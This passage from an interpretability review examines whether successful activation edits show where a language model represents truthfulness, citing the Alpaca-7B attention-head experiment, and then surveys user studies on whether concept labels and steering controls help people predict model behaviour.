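Wehner and colleagues argue that if steering a representation has the expected effect, we can be more confident that it is the right one. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed an example where this reasoning fails.

The experiment started from Inference-Time Intervention, a method from Li and colleagues that makes a model more truthful by editing attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Probes picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. The method then added a vector at each of these heads, based on the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones, over 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This looks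 like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

But a difference of averages may simply be a poor edit at heads where the probe finds little signal. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. For one layer, the edit is

r′ = r + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

Here r is the residual stream, o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that writes head h's output to the stream. Training determines a, which sets the strength for each activation, and b_h, the direction to add at head h. Only the chosen heads may have a nonzero b_h.

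Training the edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training it with all the heads. Random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the result from using all the heads. None of the 5 had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held across the model, more than 200 heads would each be enough.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A trained edit seems about as likely to succeed at a random head as at one the probe selected, so its success is almost no evidence of where the model represents truthfulness. A successful edit does show that intervening on that head can change the behaviour. To monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, we would also need to know that the behaviour depends on them.

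*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that successfully editing a stored fact does not show that the edited part of the model is necessary, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where there is stronger evidence that the fact is stored.

Wang and Veitch tested single heads because sixteen might give an edit too much freedom. They also suggest that the selected heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, since those heads did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, but they caution that this is not rigorous evidence either.

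Another objection is that restricting b_h limits only where the edit writes, while a·o still depends on the output of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from another head that appears to encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant could replace a·o, and running that version would show whether this happens. The experiment also covers only one concept in one model, so it shows that strong evidence from editing can mislead, but not how often it does.

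The claim from Wehner and colleagues holds only in a weaker form. Steering can show that changing a representation changes the output, but it can show that this representation is the one the unedited model uses only if equally well-trained edits elsewhere fail.

### Whether labels help people predict a model

Wehner and colleagues also suggest that labelled controls can give non-experts a tacit understanding of a model. The direct way to test this is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this task, following Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input.

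*ConSim* (2025) scores concept explanations by how accurately people predict the model's output on new examples, after they read a description of the task and the model's concepts and then study examples with the model's predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people predict both before and after they read an explanation, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) hides the model's answer during the test so that people can't copy it. It treats successful prediction as a minimum requirement for understanding, but successful prediction may not lead to better decisions by people and models together.

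The largest of these studies measured decisions instead of predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and Marconato, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants and 6,959 observations in total. People classified examples with help from a model that displayed its concepts and let them change the concepts' values. This helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls. Inaccurate concepts could also undermine people's trust in the model.

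*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) examines what people learn from changing concepts. Nearly 75% of lay participants' changes to accurate models switched a concept on or off, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. Experts made fewer changes over time. According to the paper, this suggests they had formed a mental model. But the experts also said they gave the model's predictions little weight, so they may just have lost interest.

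*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used forward simulation with people to study text classifiers. The paper reports that concepts found without labels can lower people's trust when the concepts highlight irrelevant words. In its method, one language model summarises each concept and another uses the summary to find the concept in new text. The method then trains the classifier to make the two agree.

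Replacing people with language models in the final test is risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that language models can make their predictions without using the explanation. A capable model may predict the answer from the question alone.

People can also like a steering control without understanding it. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people labelled sliders that steered Qwen3.5-4B's writing style and compared them with ordinary prompting. It measured effort, sense of control and preference, but not whether people could predict what a slider would do.

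None of these studies gave people a log of activation edits. A test for CRL could show participants a maths problem and the features the policy picked, then ask them to predict whether the edited model got the answer right. One group would see the real labels, another the same labels shuffled among the features, and a third only the problem. If the real labels are informative, the first group should predict most accurately. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% with 80% power would take nearly 400 independent predictions per group.
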